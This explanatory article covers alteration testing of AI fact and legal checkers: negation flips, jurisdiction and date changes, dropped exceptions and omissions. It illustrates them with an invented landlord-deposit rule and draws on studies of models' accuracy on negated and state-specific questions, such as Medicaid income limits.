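# Testing AI claims by altering them: negation, scope, exceptions and omissions

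## What the four alterations test

AI systems make factual and legal claims that people can check against a source, such as a statute, a court decision or a government web page. The usual test collects claims with known verdicts and counts how many the system judges correctly. In alteration testing, the tester also changes one part of a claim and checks whether the system's verdict changes when it should and otherwise stays the same. Four alterations suit claims about rules particularly well: reversing the claim, moving it to another jurisdiction or period, removing an exception, and leaving out a category or fact. Each targets a part of the claim that can be wrong while the rest of the sentence is correct.

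The running example is an invention, and no real State A or State B stands behind it:

> In State A, since 1 January 2025, a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days, unless the tenant owes rent; the rule covers flats, houses and mobile homes.

Suppose a system has to judge claims using this sentence as its only source. The correct verdict is "supported" if the source establishes the claim, "contradicted" if the source establishes that the claim is false, and "not established" if it does neither.

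| Alteration | Altered text | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Negation flip | *It is false that* in State A, since 1 January 2025, a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days, unless the tenant owes rent, and that the rule covers flats, houses and mobile homes. | Contradicted |
| Scope flip (place) | In *State B*, since 1 January 2025, a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days, unless the tenant owes rent; the rule covers flats, houses and mobile homes. | Not established |
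| Scope flip (time) | In State A, since *1 January 2023*, a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days, unless the tenant owes rent; the rule covers flats, houses and mobile homes. | Contradicted |
| Exception drop | In State A, since 1 January 2025, a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days; the rule covers flats, houses and mobile homes. | Contradicted |
| Omission | In State A, since 1 January 2025, a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days, unless the tenant owes rent; the rule covers flats and houses. | Supported, with a flag that mobile homes are missing |
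| Control edit (same meaning, new words) | Since the start of 2025, landlords in State A have had to give deposits back within 30 days, except where the tenant is behind with the rent; flats, houses and mobile homes all fall under the rule. | Supported |

A paired item consists of the original and one altered copy, which differ only in the chosen part. The negation row uses the clumsy "it is false that" because a more natural wording, "a landlord need not return a deposit within 30 days, unless the tenant owes rent", also reverses the exception, so that the duty seems to arise only for tenants who owe rent. With two changes, a tester could not tell which one caused a wrong verdict. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses the term "negation scope fidelity" for the requirement that the negation cover the whole original proposition.

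### Why the verdict should not always flip

Test writers are most likely to make a mistake on the State B row, where they may expect "contradicted" because the rule belongs to State A. A source that contains only State A's law does not show whether State B has the same rule. If State B's statute is added to the source, the correct verdict becomes "supported" if that statute also sets 30 days and matches on the other points, or "contradicted" if it sets 45. The altered text is identical in all these cases, so the tester cannot determine the expected response from the edit alone and needs an answer key, which is a verified list of correct verdicts.

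Dates work the same way. Take the narrower claim that a landlord in State A had to return a deposit within 30 days in March 2025, and change March to June. Both months fall after the rule's start, so the verdict should stay "supported". Attaching a date to every verdict is one way to keep track of such cases. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,913 claims taken from language models' answers to Japanese questions. Whether "Alice is the CEO of Company X" is true depends on the month, so the system under test receives the month along with the claim. The answers to 46 per cent of the questions can change over time. Annotators gave 29 per cent of the claims the third verdict, "not enough information", although all but two claims came with at least one candidate page from a trusted site.

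Users of a scheme with only two verdicts don't learn that the source contains nothing about State B. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes the two conventions such a scheme can follow. Under a closed-world assumption, a checker accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, and under an open-world assumption, it rejects a claim only if the evidence contradicts some part. The State B claim therefore fails under the closed-world rule and passes under the open-world rule.

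"Not established" also seems to be the verdict that systems get wrong most often. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, generated 3,396 claims about decisions of the New York Court of Appeals and gave seven models the full text of each decision. On average, the models wrongly accepted 4.3 per cent of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4 per cent of the claims that it did not support. Much of that gap comes from one weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted almost half of the unsupported claims, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted fewer than 4 per cent. Without Llama, the average for unsupported claims drops to about 10 per cent, which is still more than twice the rate for contradicted ones.

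If the expected response to every alteration were a change to "contradicted", the battery would miss this weakness. Worse, a system that had learned to answer "contradicted" whenever a claim looked altered would get full marks. Control edits, and scope changes that don't affect the verdict, protect against this.

### A false rule and a misleading one

An exception drop and an omission both delete words, but only the exception drop makes the claim false. Deleting "unless the tenant owes rent" broadens the rule, so that even a tenant three months in arrears would get a deposit back within 30 days, which the source contradicts. Deleting "mobile homes" leaves a sentence that is true but misleading. The rule does cover flats and houses, but a tenant in a mobile home who reads the shortened sentence will probably conclude that the rule offers no protection.

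An alteration is an omission only if the remaining text is still true, and a single word can change whether it is. "The rule covers *only* flats and houses" is false because "only" presents an incomplete list as complete. "Landlords *generally* have to return a deposit within 30 days" is true even without the exception, because "generally" allows for exceptions, so leaving the exception out is an omission.

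So a checker that tests whether each sentence in an answer is supported will correctly return "supported" for the omission. An omission check has to look for what should be in the answer but isn't. Its answer key is a list of required elements (here flats, houses and mobile homes) rather than a verdict.

AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset of real-world claims, has a fourth label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking, which is the closest published verdict to "half-truth". Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave 150 claims with that label to four models acting as judges. Although the instructions described the label in detail, the models returned a plain "supports" or "refutes" for between 21 and 48 per cent of the claims. The label fits omissions imperfectly because it records evidence that points both ways, whereas nothing in the deposit rule conflicts with anything else. Xu also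 warns that nobody has independently validated the labels. More usefully for omission checks, two of the judges, when asked in a fresh context whether the evidence was two-sided, identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had just got wrong. This is some reason to ask about completeness separately rather than expect a single verdict to cover it.

Exception drops are hard to detect because they leave the most prominent part of the claim untouched. The 30-day deadline, for example, is still correct. Liu and colleagues wrote scientific claims in which the prominent part is true and a less prominent part is false, and compared them with ordinary false claims. All eight commercial models they tested did worse on the new claims. On claims about charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87 per cent of the ordinary false claims but 61 per cent of the new ones, while GPT-5.4 fell only from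 93 to 88 per cent. When Demir and Canbaz changed conditions in legal claims, accuracy was high, averaging 97 per cent. This is probably because their edits stated the contradiction explicitly ("admissible if" became "admissible regardless of"), whereas a deleted clause leaves no phrase for the checker to notice.

### Answering models and checkers

The alterations can test an answering model, which makes the claim or answers the question, or a checker, which decides whether a source supports a claim. People usually call a checker built on a language model an LLM judge. Each system has its own error rate. In the benchmark of Niwa and colleagues, eleven language models wrote the answers, and about one in five of the claims that the evidence could settle was wrong. Six models then served as checkers, and all six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary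 ones.

The same alteration tests an answering model and a checker differently. An answering model receives an altered question, such as how long a landlord in State B has to return a deposit. It passes if it knows State B's law, finds it, or admits that it has done neither. A checker receives the altered claim with State A's rule. It passes only if it sets aside anything it knows about State B, so knowledge that would help a model answer the question can make the same model fail as a checker.

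Demir and Canbaz saw this when they went through the 27 claims that defeated at least six of their seven models. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision itself mentioned only a violation of Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a). The plain-English description of that section is accurate, and the models frequently marked the claim as supported, apparently because they knew what the section was about. (A practising lawyer might well side with the models on this one. The strict label makes sense only if the purpose is to find out whether a checker sticks to its source.)

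Conversely, a checker that has the rule and the altered claim side by side may spot the missing exception, while an answering model working from memory never recalls it. With omissions, the answering model has to list all three types of dwelling unprompted, and the checker has to notice that one is missing. Passing in one role is therefore weak evidence about the other, even when the same language model fills both. When a checker grades the answering model, the checker's mistakes affect the answering model's score, which is a good reason to run the alterations on the checker first.

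### Where the method comes from

Testing through altered copies is older than language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addresses the oracle problem, which arises when nobody can readily determine a program's correct output. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Checking that a path is the shortest may be impractical, but in a network without one-way links, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. The tester can therefore run the program in both directions and, if the distances differ, conclude that it has a bug without knowing the right answer.

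Such a rule connecting several inputs with their outputs is a metamorphic relation. In the notation of Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, a relation for a system $f$ and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ (with $n \geq 2$) is an implication

$$R_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)),$$

where $R_i$ is a relation between the inputs and $R_o$ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. The system fails the test when $R_i$ is true and $R_o$ is false.

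For a negation flip, let $f$ be a checker working from one fixed source, and let $x_2$ be the denial of the whole of $x_1$. Let $s$ be the function that swaps "supported" and "contradicted" and leaves "not established" alone. The relation is

$$x_2 = \neg x_1 \Rightarrow f(x_2) = s(f(x_1)).$$

If the checker finds the deposit rule supported, it must find the denial contradicted. If the source neither supports nor contradicts the rule, it neither supports nor contradicts the denial. This holds for any claim and any consistent source, so a tester can apply it to thousands of claims without an answer key. For control edits, the verdict must stay the same, $f(x_2) = f(x_1)$. Moving a claim from State A to State B creates no fixed relation between the verdicts, because the verdict on State A's rule does not determine the verdict on State B's.

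These relations test consistency, which doesn't guarantee correctness. A checker can satisfy the negation relation while wrongly labelling the deposit rule contradicted and its denial supported. A failed test can also be a false alarm. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier papers and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models, in some 560,000 tests. On average 18 per cent of the tests failed, but only about 60 per cent of the 937 failures they inspected by hand were genuine faults. The technique has still become popular. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine the two.

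Two papers from 2020 brought this approach into mainstream language research. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented CheckList, a method and software tool that includes one type of test in which the output must stay the same and another in which it must change in a known direction. Both can use similar edits, such as replacing one place name with another, and the task determines whether the output should change. Replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline should not change whether a system classifies the tweet as positive or negative, yet the five systems they tested changed their output in 6 to 21 per cent of cases. For a system that detects duplicate questions, replacing England with Turkey in just one of two questions about population must change the answer to "not duplicates".

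Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small changes to existing test items that usually altered the correct label. They did this for ten datasets and found performance up to 25 per cent lower than on the original items. They also counted a system as consistent on a set only if it was right on every member. This measure was the forerunner of pair accuracy, the share of paired items on which a system is right both times. They distinguished contrast sets from adversarial examples, where the correct label stays the same and the edit is meant to trick the model into changing its output. Potts (2020), in *Adversarial testing*, described to students at Stanford an early negation test that belongs with the adversarial examples. It added "and false is not true" to the end of a sentence, which introduces the word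 "not" without changing whether the sentence is true, so it was a control edit even though it was called a negation test.

### No common standard

A literature search in October 2026 found no published standard that combines all four alterations. Demir and Canbaz probably come closest. They use three verdicts, reverse the outcomes of cases and alter conditions, but they do not move claims to another place or period or check for omissions. (Their "missing detail" items add a detail that the decision lacks, rather than leave one out.) Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025), in *AdvERSEM*, negate claims, change dates and numbers, and record for each type of edit whether the verdict should hold or flip. They use only two verdicts and do not cover exceptions or omissions. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests LLM judges on illogical steps and coverage in mathematical reasoning. *Sycophants in the Courtroom*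 (2026) alters effective dates and the ranking of norms in legal texts to mislead the model. Other papers test only one alteration, such as *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) on old and new versions of Chinese civil law, or *Confidently Wrong* (2026) on exceptions nested inside exceptions.

Anyone who wants to test all four alterations therefore has to combine benchmarks from separate lines of research, which differ in their verdicts, sources and terminology. For example, Demir and Canbaz use "scope contradiction" to mean a tampered condition, which is much closer to a dropped exception than to a change of place or date. As a result, scores from two of these benchmarks can have the same label but measure different things.

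## Negating the claim

The effect of adding "not" to a claim depends on where the word goes. In the deposit rule, adding it to the landlord's duty may cancel the duty or turn it into a prohibition, while adding it to the "unless" clause changes which tenants benefit. The verdict switches predictably between "supported" and "contradicted" only if the new claim is true in exactly the cases where the original is false.

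### Denying the whole claim

So, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Thunder-NUBench*, built a benchmark around this difference. A model reads a sentence and has to pick its standard negation, the one that denies the whole proposition, from four options. The deposit rule would produce options like these:

| Kind of edit | Altered rule | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Standard negation | *It is false that* a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days, unless the tenant owes rent. | True exactly when the original is false |
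| Local negation | A landlord must return a deposit within 30 days, unless the tenant *does not* owe rent. | A different rule, for different tenants |
| Contradiction | A landlord may keep any deposit for 60 days. | The two cannot both be true, but both can be false |
| Paraphrase | Landlords have 30 days to give a deposit back, except where the tenant is behind with the rent. | Same meaning |

In a simple sentence, standard negation reverses the main verb. For longer sentences, So and colleagues borrow three rules from logic. With $\neg$ for "not", $\land$ for "and", $\lor$ for "or" and $\to$ for "if ... then", they are:

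$$\neg(P \land Q) \equiv \neg P \lor \neg Q$$
$$\neg(P \lor Q) \equiv \neg P \land \neg Q$$
$$\neg(P \to Q) \equiv P \land \neg Q$$

The first rule applies to lists. The negation of "the rule covers flats and houses" is that it leaves out at least one of them. "The rule covers neither flats nor houses" is not the negation, because both sentences are false if the rule covers only flats. The third rule applies to conditions. "If the tenant owes no rent, the landlord must return the deposit" is false when a tenant owes no rent and the landlord still has no duty to return the deposit. A tester who instead negates both halves gets "if the tenant owes rent, the landlord need not return the deposit", which is true because it restates the exception.

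Logicians call a claim and its exact denial contradictories. Contraries are two claims that can't both be true but can both be false, and most of what So and colleagues label "contradiction" is of this kind. They give the example of one claim that a person was born in France and another that the same person was born in Italy, which are both false if the person was born in Spain. Opposites can be either contradictories or contraries. "Dead" is the exact denial of "alive", but a person can be neither happy nor unhappy.

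Two contrary claims cannot both be true, but they can both be false. A test can therefore rely on a contrary to turn a true claim into a false one, but not to turn a false claim into a true one.

### "Need not" and "must not"

Legal claims run into this problem constantly, because English has two ways of negating "must". Take a tenant who owes no rent. State A's law could treat the return of the deposit within 30 days in three ways:

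| State A's law | "Must return" | "Need not return" | "Must not return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires return within 30 days | True | False | False |
| Leaves the landlord free to choose | False | True | False |
| Forbids return within 30 days | False | True | True |

"Need not return" is the exact denial of "must return", while "must not return" is only a contrary, since it and "must return" can both be false. The source in the running example requires return, so the first row applies and both altered claims should be judged "contradicted". A tester who alters only true claims may never notice the difference between the two negations.

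Now suppose that the law leaves the landlord free, and an AI system wrongly claims that landlords must return deposits within 30 days. The source supports "need not return" but contradicts "must not return". If the answer key swaps the verdict mechanically, it will mark a correct checker wrong on "must not". Both wordings are worth including, as separate tests with separate keys. "Need not" tests whether the system notices that the duty has gone, and "must not" tests whether it can tell the absence of a duty from a prohibition. (Translators should be careful here, since German *muss nicht* means "need not".)

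### Checking probabilities

Some systems give a probability instead of a verdict. Since exactly one of a claim $A$ and its standard negation is true, the two probabilities have to satisfy

$$P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1.$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.80 that State A's deadline is 30 days and, in a separate conversation, 0.35 that it is not. These should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.15. Whatever probability the evidence justifies, the errors in the two answers add up to at least 0.15. At least one answer is therefore off by 0.075 or more, though we can't tell which from this check alone.

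This makes it useful for testing forecasting models, because a tester can find an inconsistency years before the outcome of a forecast is known. A tester can ask today for the probability that State A will shorten its deadline before 2028, and then for the probability that it won't. Suppose the answers are again 0.80 and 0.35. If tickets paying £1 on each outcome were sold at those prices, buying both would cost £1.15 and return only £1, whatever State A did.

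The two questions must be exact opposites. The probabilities that State A will shorten the deadline and that State A will lengthen it can correctly add up to less than 1, because State A may leave the deadline unchanged. The tester should also ask the questions in separate conversations, because otherwise the model can subtract its first answer from 1. Even then, a pass is weak evidence, since a model that answers 0.5 to every question always passes.

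A checker with three verdicts needs a different version of the test. A tester can run the checker many times and record how often it finds $A$ supported and how often it finds "not $A$" supported. The two shares may add up to less than 1 because the source may not settle whether $A$ is true, so only a sum above 1 is a sign of inconsistency.

### Repeating the answer the question rules out

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, an October 2026 paper from Seoul National University, tests eight models on negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city except Madrid is a correct answer. The researchers drew on six existing benchmarks: two on facts (PopQA and RippleEdits), two on reasoning about invented worlds (PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds) and two on images (GQA and PTR). They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each item and kept the rest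 of the input the same.

These edits produced 126,756 pairs, of which 105,048 passed a validity filter that used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as the judge. Luna rejected few items for bad grammar or ambiguity, but judged that in 16.9 per cent the negation did not cover the whole original question. "Never" accounted for 84 per cent of these failures. For example, "What is never the capital of India?" covers all times, while the original question covers only the present. Three of the researchers checked 240 items by hand and thought Luna had been strict, especially about "never". Still, testers have good reason to avoid the word when reversing a claim about current law.

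The researchers then applied three measures in sequence. They first checked whether the model had answered the original question correctly. Among the correct cases, they counted how often the answer changed under negation. Among the changed answers, they counted how many were still of the right kind, such as a city for a question about capitals. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Model | Original answer correct | Answer changed under negation | Changed answer of the right kind |
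|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |

Even the best model repeated the ruled-out answer in more than a third of the cases it had originally got right. On average across the six open models, repetition rose with confidence in the original answer, though the strength and shape of the link varied between models. Models also tended to give particular answers to negated questions. A model that usually answers Paris when told to avoid a country's capital is especially likely to repeat the ruled-out answer when the country is France.

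GPT-5.6 Luna also marked all the answers, including its own. Its marking was probably sound, since it agreed with the human majority in 96 per cent of decisions on 240 hand-checked items answered by Gemma 3 12B. The hand check did not include Luna's own answers.

I would be more worried about the questions.

People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and someone who got that question in a text message might well assume the "not" was a mistake and reply "Madrid". The filter did not remove such questions because the judge was instructed to assess grammar and ignore naturalness. Assuming a mistake could also explain the link with confidence, since a reader who is sure of the answer has more reason to think the "not" is unintended.

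The results on RippleEdits suggest that charitable reading does not fully explain why models repeat the original answer. Its items are unfinished statements, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", which leave less room for a charitable reading than an odd question does. Yet all eight models repeated the original answer more often on RippleEdits than on PopQA. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, changed its answer in 44 per cent of cases on RippleEdits and 55 per cent on PopQA.

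For the deposit rule, a tester can avoid the problem with a question a tenant might really ask, such as "Which types of home does the rule not cover?" If the answer is "flats", the model has ignored the negation.

### How "not" changes an answer inside a model

The Seoul researchers also examined the internal workings of four open models. In the psychological accounts they cite, people who read a negated sentence use the original meaning to work out what to exclude, so they think of Madrid and rule it out. The models appeared to suppress Madrid without using it in this way.

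The researchers compared each model's internal state at the last position in the prompt, where the answer forms, with and without the negation. In Gemma 3 12B, the difference pointed in a similar direction for all kinds of questions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean difference (1 would be a perfect match). The difference therefore worked more like a general signal for "negated" than like a specific replacement answer. Subtracting this signal restored the original answer in up to 49 per cent of cases.

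The signal makes some attention heads, which are components that draw information from other words in the prompt, take less from "Spain", and this weakens the retrieval of Madrid. It makes other heads take more from "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. It then causes a small group of neurons to promote favoured cities such as Paris, largely regardless of the original answer. No step reliably makes sure that the favoured city differs from the one to avoid.

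When Gemma 3 12B repeated its answer, the same process occurred but was weaker. One head cut its attention to words such as "Spain" from 36 to 9 per cent in successful cases, but only from 38 to 17 per cent in failures. In cases where the model had always repeated its answer, doubling the negation's effect on 256 selected neurons reduced repetition to 59 per cent. The researchers also trained the model to make a larger correction when it was more confident in its original answer. The share of changed answers then rose from 58 to 97 per cent on PopQA and from 47 to 85 per cent on the other five benchmarks, which were not part of the training.

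These experiments show that weak suppression contributes to repetition, but not why suppression is too weak in a given case. Stronger retrieval of the original answer does not seem to explain it in the four models the researchers measured. In three of them, the retrieval heads' support for that answer did not clearly differ between failures and successes, and in the fourth, support was lower in failures. The researchers could not examine the retrieval heads in GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, so the mechanism in those models is unknown.

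### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Models can score very differently on two negations with the same literal meaning. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 yes-or-no prompts about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In one prompt, they stated that Savir must be at the party and asked whether it is correct that he is probably there. To negate the question, they asked either "Is it incorrect that...?" or "Is it not correct that...?", and did the same with "invalid" and "not valid". Average accuracy was 52.3 per cent with the prefix "in-" and 33.6 per cent with "not". For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 78.5 and 17.5 per cent.

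Guessing on yes-or-no questions gives a score of about 50 per cent, so a score of 17.5 per cent suggests that the model consistently read the questions differently from the answer key. "Is it not correct that he is probably there?" is also an ordinary way to seek agreement, and a listener who takes it that way will say yes. Sonnet said yes to 84.5 per cent of the "not" questions, compared with 23.5 per cent of the prefix questions. If the "not" questions were read as seeking agreement, its score would be about 82 per cent. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity, which probably explains much of the gap for the strongest models. It can't explain all of it, because "Is it not probable that...?" invites the same reading, and average accuracy on that form was 56.5 per cent, about the same as for "Is it incorrect that...?" (56.0 per cent).

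"Is it false that...?" had the highest accuracy of the negated forms, at 58.4 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for "Is it true that...?". This somewhat supports using "it is false that" in altered claims, even though the phrase is clumsy. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so these scores are for immediate answers.

Many models also tended to give the same answer regardless of the logic. Qwen3 0.6B got 54.8 per cent of all prompts right by nearly always answering yes. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculated accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no, and used the lower figure. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50 per cent on this measure. Excluding the negated questions raised the number only to ten, so negation can't be the main cause of the bias.

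### When "disagree" counts as support

The most dramatic figure in this literature results from how the answers were scored. In January 2026, Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas for *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026). In one, a repairman could rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, separately, with "He should not rob the store". Disagreeing with the second statement counted as endorsing the robbery. Across all the dilemmas, four small open models were scored as endorsing the proposed action 24 per cent of the time when the statement said "should" and 77 per cent when it said "should not".

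But 77 per cent endorsement under "should not" means only that the models agreed with "should not" 23 per cent of the time. They agreed with "should" at almost the same rate, so they rejected each statement about three times out of four. Elkins and Chun apply a version of the probability check to these agreement rates. If $p_0$ is the rate for "should" and $p_1$ the rate for "should not", then $p_0 + p_1 - 1$ should be zero. It was −0.54 for the small open models, −0.08 for the American commercial models and +0.16 for the Chinese ones. They interpret the large negative value as blindness to negation, but a habit of answering "disagree" would produce the same value.

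"Should" and "should not" are also contraries, so someone who considers an act optional can reject both without contradiction. This mattered little, because when two annotators labelled 198 responses, only one ended up in the "permissible but not required" category.

The annotation did expose a larger problem, as 39 of 102 responses that the scoring had counted as endorsements did not endorse the action, and 25 of those opposed it overall. In the estimates based on human labels, endorsement across all models was 34 per cent under "should" and 26 per cent under "should not", a modest shift in the opposite direction. Elkins and Chun therefore treat the 77 per cent as an upper bound, but Hasan and colleagues cite it without that qualification.

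Some of the instability is real, since all 16 models varied more between wordings than chance would explain. Reasoning seems to help. Across four wordings, two of them more complex than a plain "should" or "should not", Grok 4.1's endorsement rate varied by 47 percentage points without reasoning and by 20 with it. The Seoul researchers do not report, even in their appendices, whether their models could reason before answering. This matters because the repetition rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna might be quite different with the reasoning setting switched.

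### Rejecting false claims and confirming true ones

A checker has to reject the false statement in a pair and also confirm the true one. In *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, Catalán Gris and Gerdes found that GPT-5.2 was far better at rejecting false statements than at confirming true ones. They took 235 statements from 11 articles in the linguistics journal *Glossa*, treated them as true, and gave each one two false counterparts. A program wrote the first by inserting a negation. Language models drafted the second, a contradiction without words such as "no" or "not", and the researchers reviewed it. GPT-5.2 judged each statement true or false without being given a source.

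The system rejected 89 per cent of the simple negations and 92 per cent of the contradictions, but it confirmed only 52 per cent of the true statements. These figures put its pair accuracy on the simple negations between about 40 and 52 per cent, depending on how often its errors fall on the same pairs. A test with only negated claims would have missed its weakness on true statements, since a system that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

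Catalán Gris and Gerdes attribute the pattern more to caution than to ignorance. The format may have encouraged this, because the model had no third verdict to choose when it could neither confirm nor refute a technical claim about Basque syntax. Presentation also affected the results. When GPT-5.2 judged statements in lists of ten, it confirmed 69 per cent of the true ones but rejected only 81 per cent of the contradictions. When it had to choose between a true statement and a false counterpart, it chose the true one in 73 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the order and the type of falsehood. Choosing the better of two statements is easier than judging one alone, so the checker should receive the statements in a pair separately. These results come from one model and one journal, in a field where experts often disagree about what is true.

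One of their examples also shows how an automatic edit can miss the exact denial. The original claim is that in Warlpiri, an Australian language, all intransitive verbs combine with an absolutive subject. The program changed this to say that intransitive verbs do not combine with one, but the exact denial is that *not all* of them do. The program's version is a contrary, meaning that it and the original could both be false, so it is certain to be false here only because the original is true.

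When a checker does have a source, the number of possible verdicts determines which negations have a predictable result. AdvERSEM, by Dhole and colleagues, has only two verdicts. In a scheme with just "supported" and "unsupported", the negation of a supported claim is always unsupported. The negation of an unsupported claim is supported only if the source contradicts the original claim. If the source doesn't mention the matter, both claims are unsupported, and the checker should keep its verdict. Adding detail to a claim has a predictable result only if the claim is unsupported, because it stays unsupported whatever the detail. A supported claim, such as the 30-day deadline, stays supported only if the source also supports the new detail, such as a requirement that the landlord pay by bank transfer.

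## Changing the jurisdiction

The wording of a rule rarely shows where it applies. "A landlord must return a deposit within 30 days" could come from State A or State B, so an AI system can reproduce a real rule accurately but assign it to the wrong place. A tester can catch this error by changing only the place and comparing each answer with a verified value for that place.

### One wording, many places

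The tester writes a question with a slot for the jurisdiction, fills the slot with each jurisdiction in turn, and takes the correct answers from a table that covers them all. Hariri and Ho (2025) built the LaborBench benchmark this way in *AI for Statutory Simplification*. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months a year comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws, and publish the results in 200 pages of tables. Hariri and Ho turned the column headings into templates for questions such as whether a claimant in a given state can choose to have state income tax withheld from benefits. This produced about 3,700 questions, with answers taken from the rows. The best of the five models they tested, all now old, had an accuracy of 68 per cent.

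For the deposit rule, suppose the source contains the statutes of States A, B and C but not State D. The claim is "The deadline for returning a deposit in this state is 30 days."

| Place in the claim | Deadline in the source | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 30 days | Supported |
| State B | 45 days | Contradicted |
| State C | 30 days | Supported |
| State D | None given | Not established |

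State C has the same rule as State A, so it serves as the control. A system that changes its verdict whenever the jurisdiction changes will get State C wrong.

The claim in the table gives the exact deadline, which the running example does not. If State C's deadline were 21 days, "A landlord must return a deposit within 30 days" would still be true there, because a landlord who must return the deposit within 21 days must also return it within 30. A tester who expected "contradicted" would then mark a careful checker wrong. "The deadline is 30 days" would be false in State C, so "contradicted" would be the correct answer.

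### Widening and narrowing the claim

A tester can also widen a claim from one state to every state, or narrow it in the other direction. A claim about every state is true only if it is true of each one, so the verdicts are related as follows:

| Verdict on the original claim | After widening from State A to every state | After narrowing from every state to State A |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Could be any of the three | Supported |
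| Contradicted | Contradicted | Could be any of the three |
| Not established | Contradicted or not established | Supported or not established |

Two of these results are certain. If the 30-day deadline is wrong for State A, it can't be right for every state, and if it is right for every state, it must be right for State A. Like the negation relation, they need no answer key. The other results depend on what the source contains about the other states.

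The most useful test is probably to widen a supported claim from State A to the whole country when the source contains only State A's statute. The correct verdict is then "not established", and a system that generalizes from one state's law will get it wrong.

The altered claim should include the word "every". Without it, "American landlords have 30 days to return a deposit" could mean all landlords or only some, and the claim that some state has a 30-day deadline is still supported if State A has one.

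### Medicaid limits in 51 jurisdictions

Unlike a wrong yes-or-no answer, a wrong number can hint at its source, because it may match the correct number for another state. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) applied this idea to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Each state has its own income limits, which Feng expressed as percentages of the federal poverty level.

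The questions asked for three income limits as of July 2025: the highest for coverage in pregnancy, the highest for infants under one, and the standard for parents and other caretakers. Some published tables add an income allowance of 5 percentage points and others leave it out, so each question specified whether to include it. Three limits in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia made 153 items. The answers came from the official data book of MACPAC, a commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. Feng compared the pregnancy and infant limits with figures from KFF, a health policy organisation, and 101 of 102 agreed, but the parent standards had no second check.

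Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol every question twice, each time in a new request. The models had no search tools and did little or no reasoning before answering. They answered correctly in 48 to 68 per cent of responses about pregnancy and infants, and in 21 to 28 per cent of responses about parents.

Before collecting the data, Feng registered an order of categories and assigned each response to the first one that fitted:

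1. unreadable
2. correct
3. the right state's current limit, with the 5 points handled the other way
4. the right state's limit from an earlier year, back to 2018
5. a standard federal figure (100, 133 or 138 per cent)
6. another state's current limit, with or without the 5 points
7. none of these

An item counted as a substitution only if both responses gave the same number and that number fell into the sixth category. GPT-5.6 Sol had 25 such items, or 40 per cent of its repeated errors, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 10, or 20 per cent. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's 405 per cent as New Mexico's limit for infants. Claude gave a limit of 218 per cent for Indiana, which is correct for Kentucky but matches no Indiana value from 2018 to 2025.

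For parents, both models' repeated errors were more often outdated figures than figures from another state. Some states set this standard in dollars, so the equivalent percentage changes each year.

### Oklahoma's 41 per cent

Claude gave 41 per cent as Oklahoma's standard for parents. That was Oklahoma's standard in 2018 but no longer is, so under Feng's order of categories the answer is out of date rather than from the wrong state. A tester with a table of only current limits would conclude that Claude had confused Oklahoma with Iowa, where 41 per cent is the current standard.

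Feng counted the substitutions four times, each time ruling out more of the asked state's own numbers:

| Wrong answers that match another state's limit | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 37 | 47 |
| Excluding the asked state's limit with the 5 points handled the other way, and its limits in three earlier data books | 16 | 32 |
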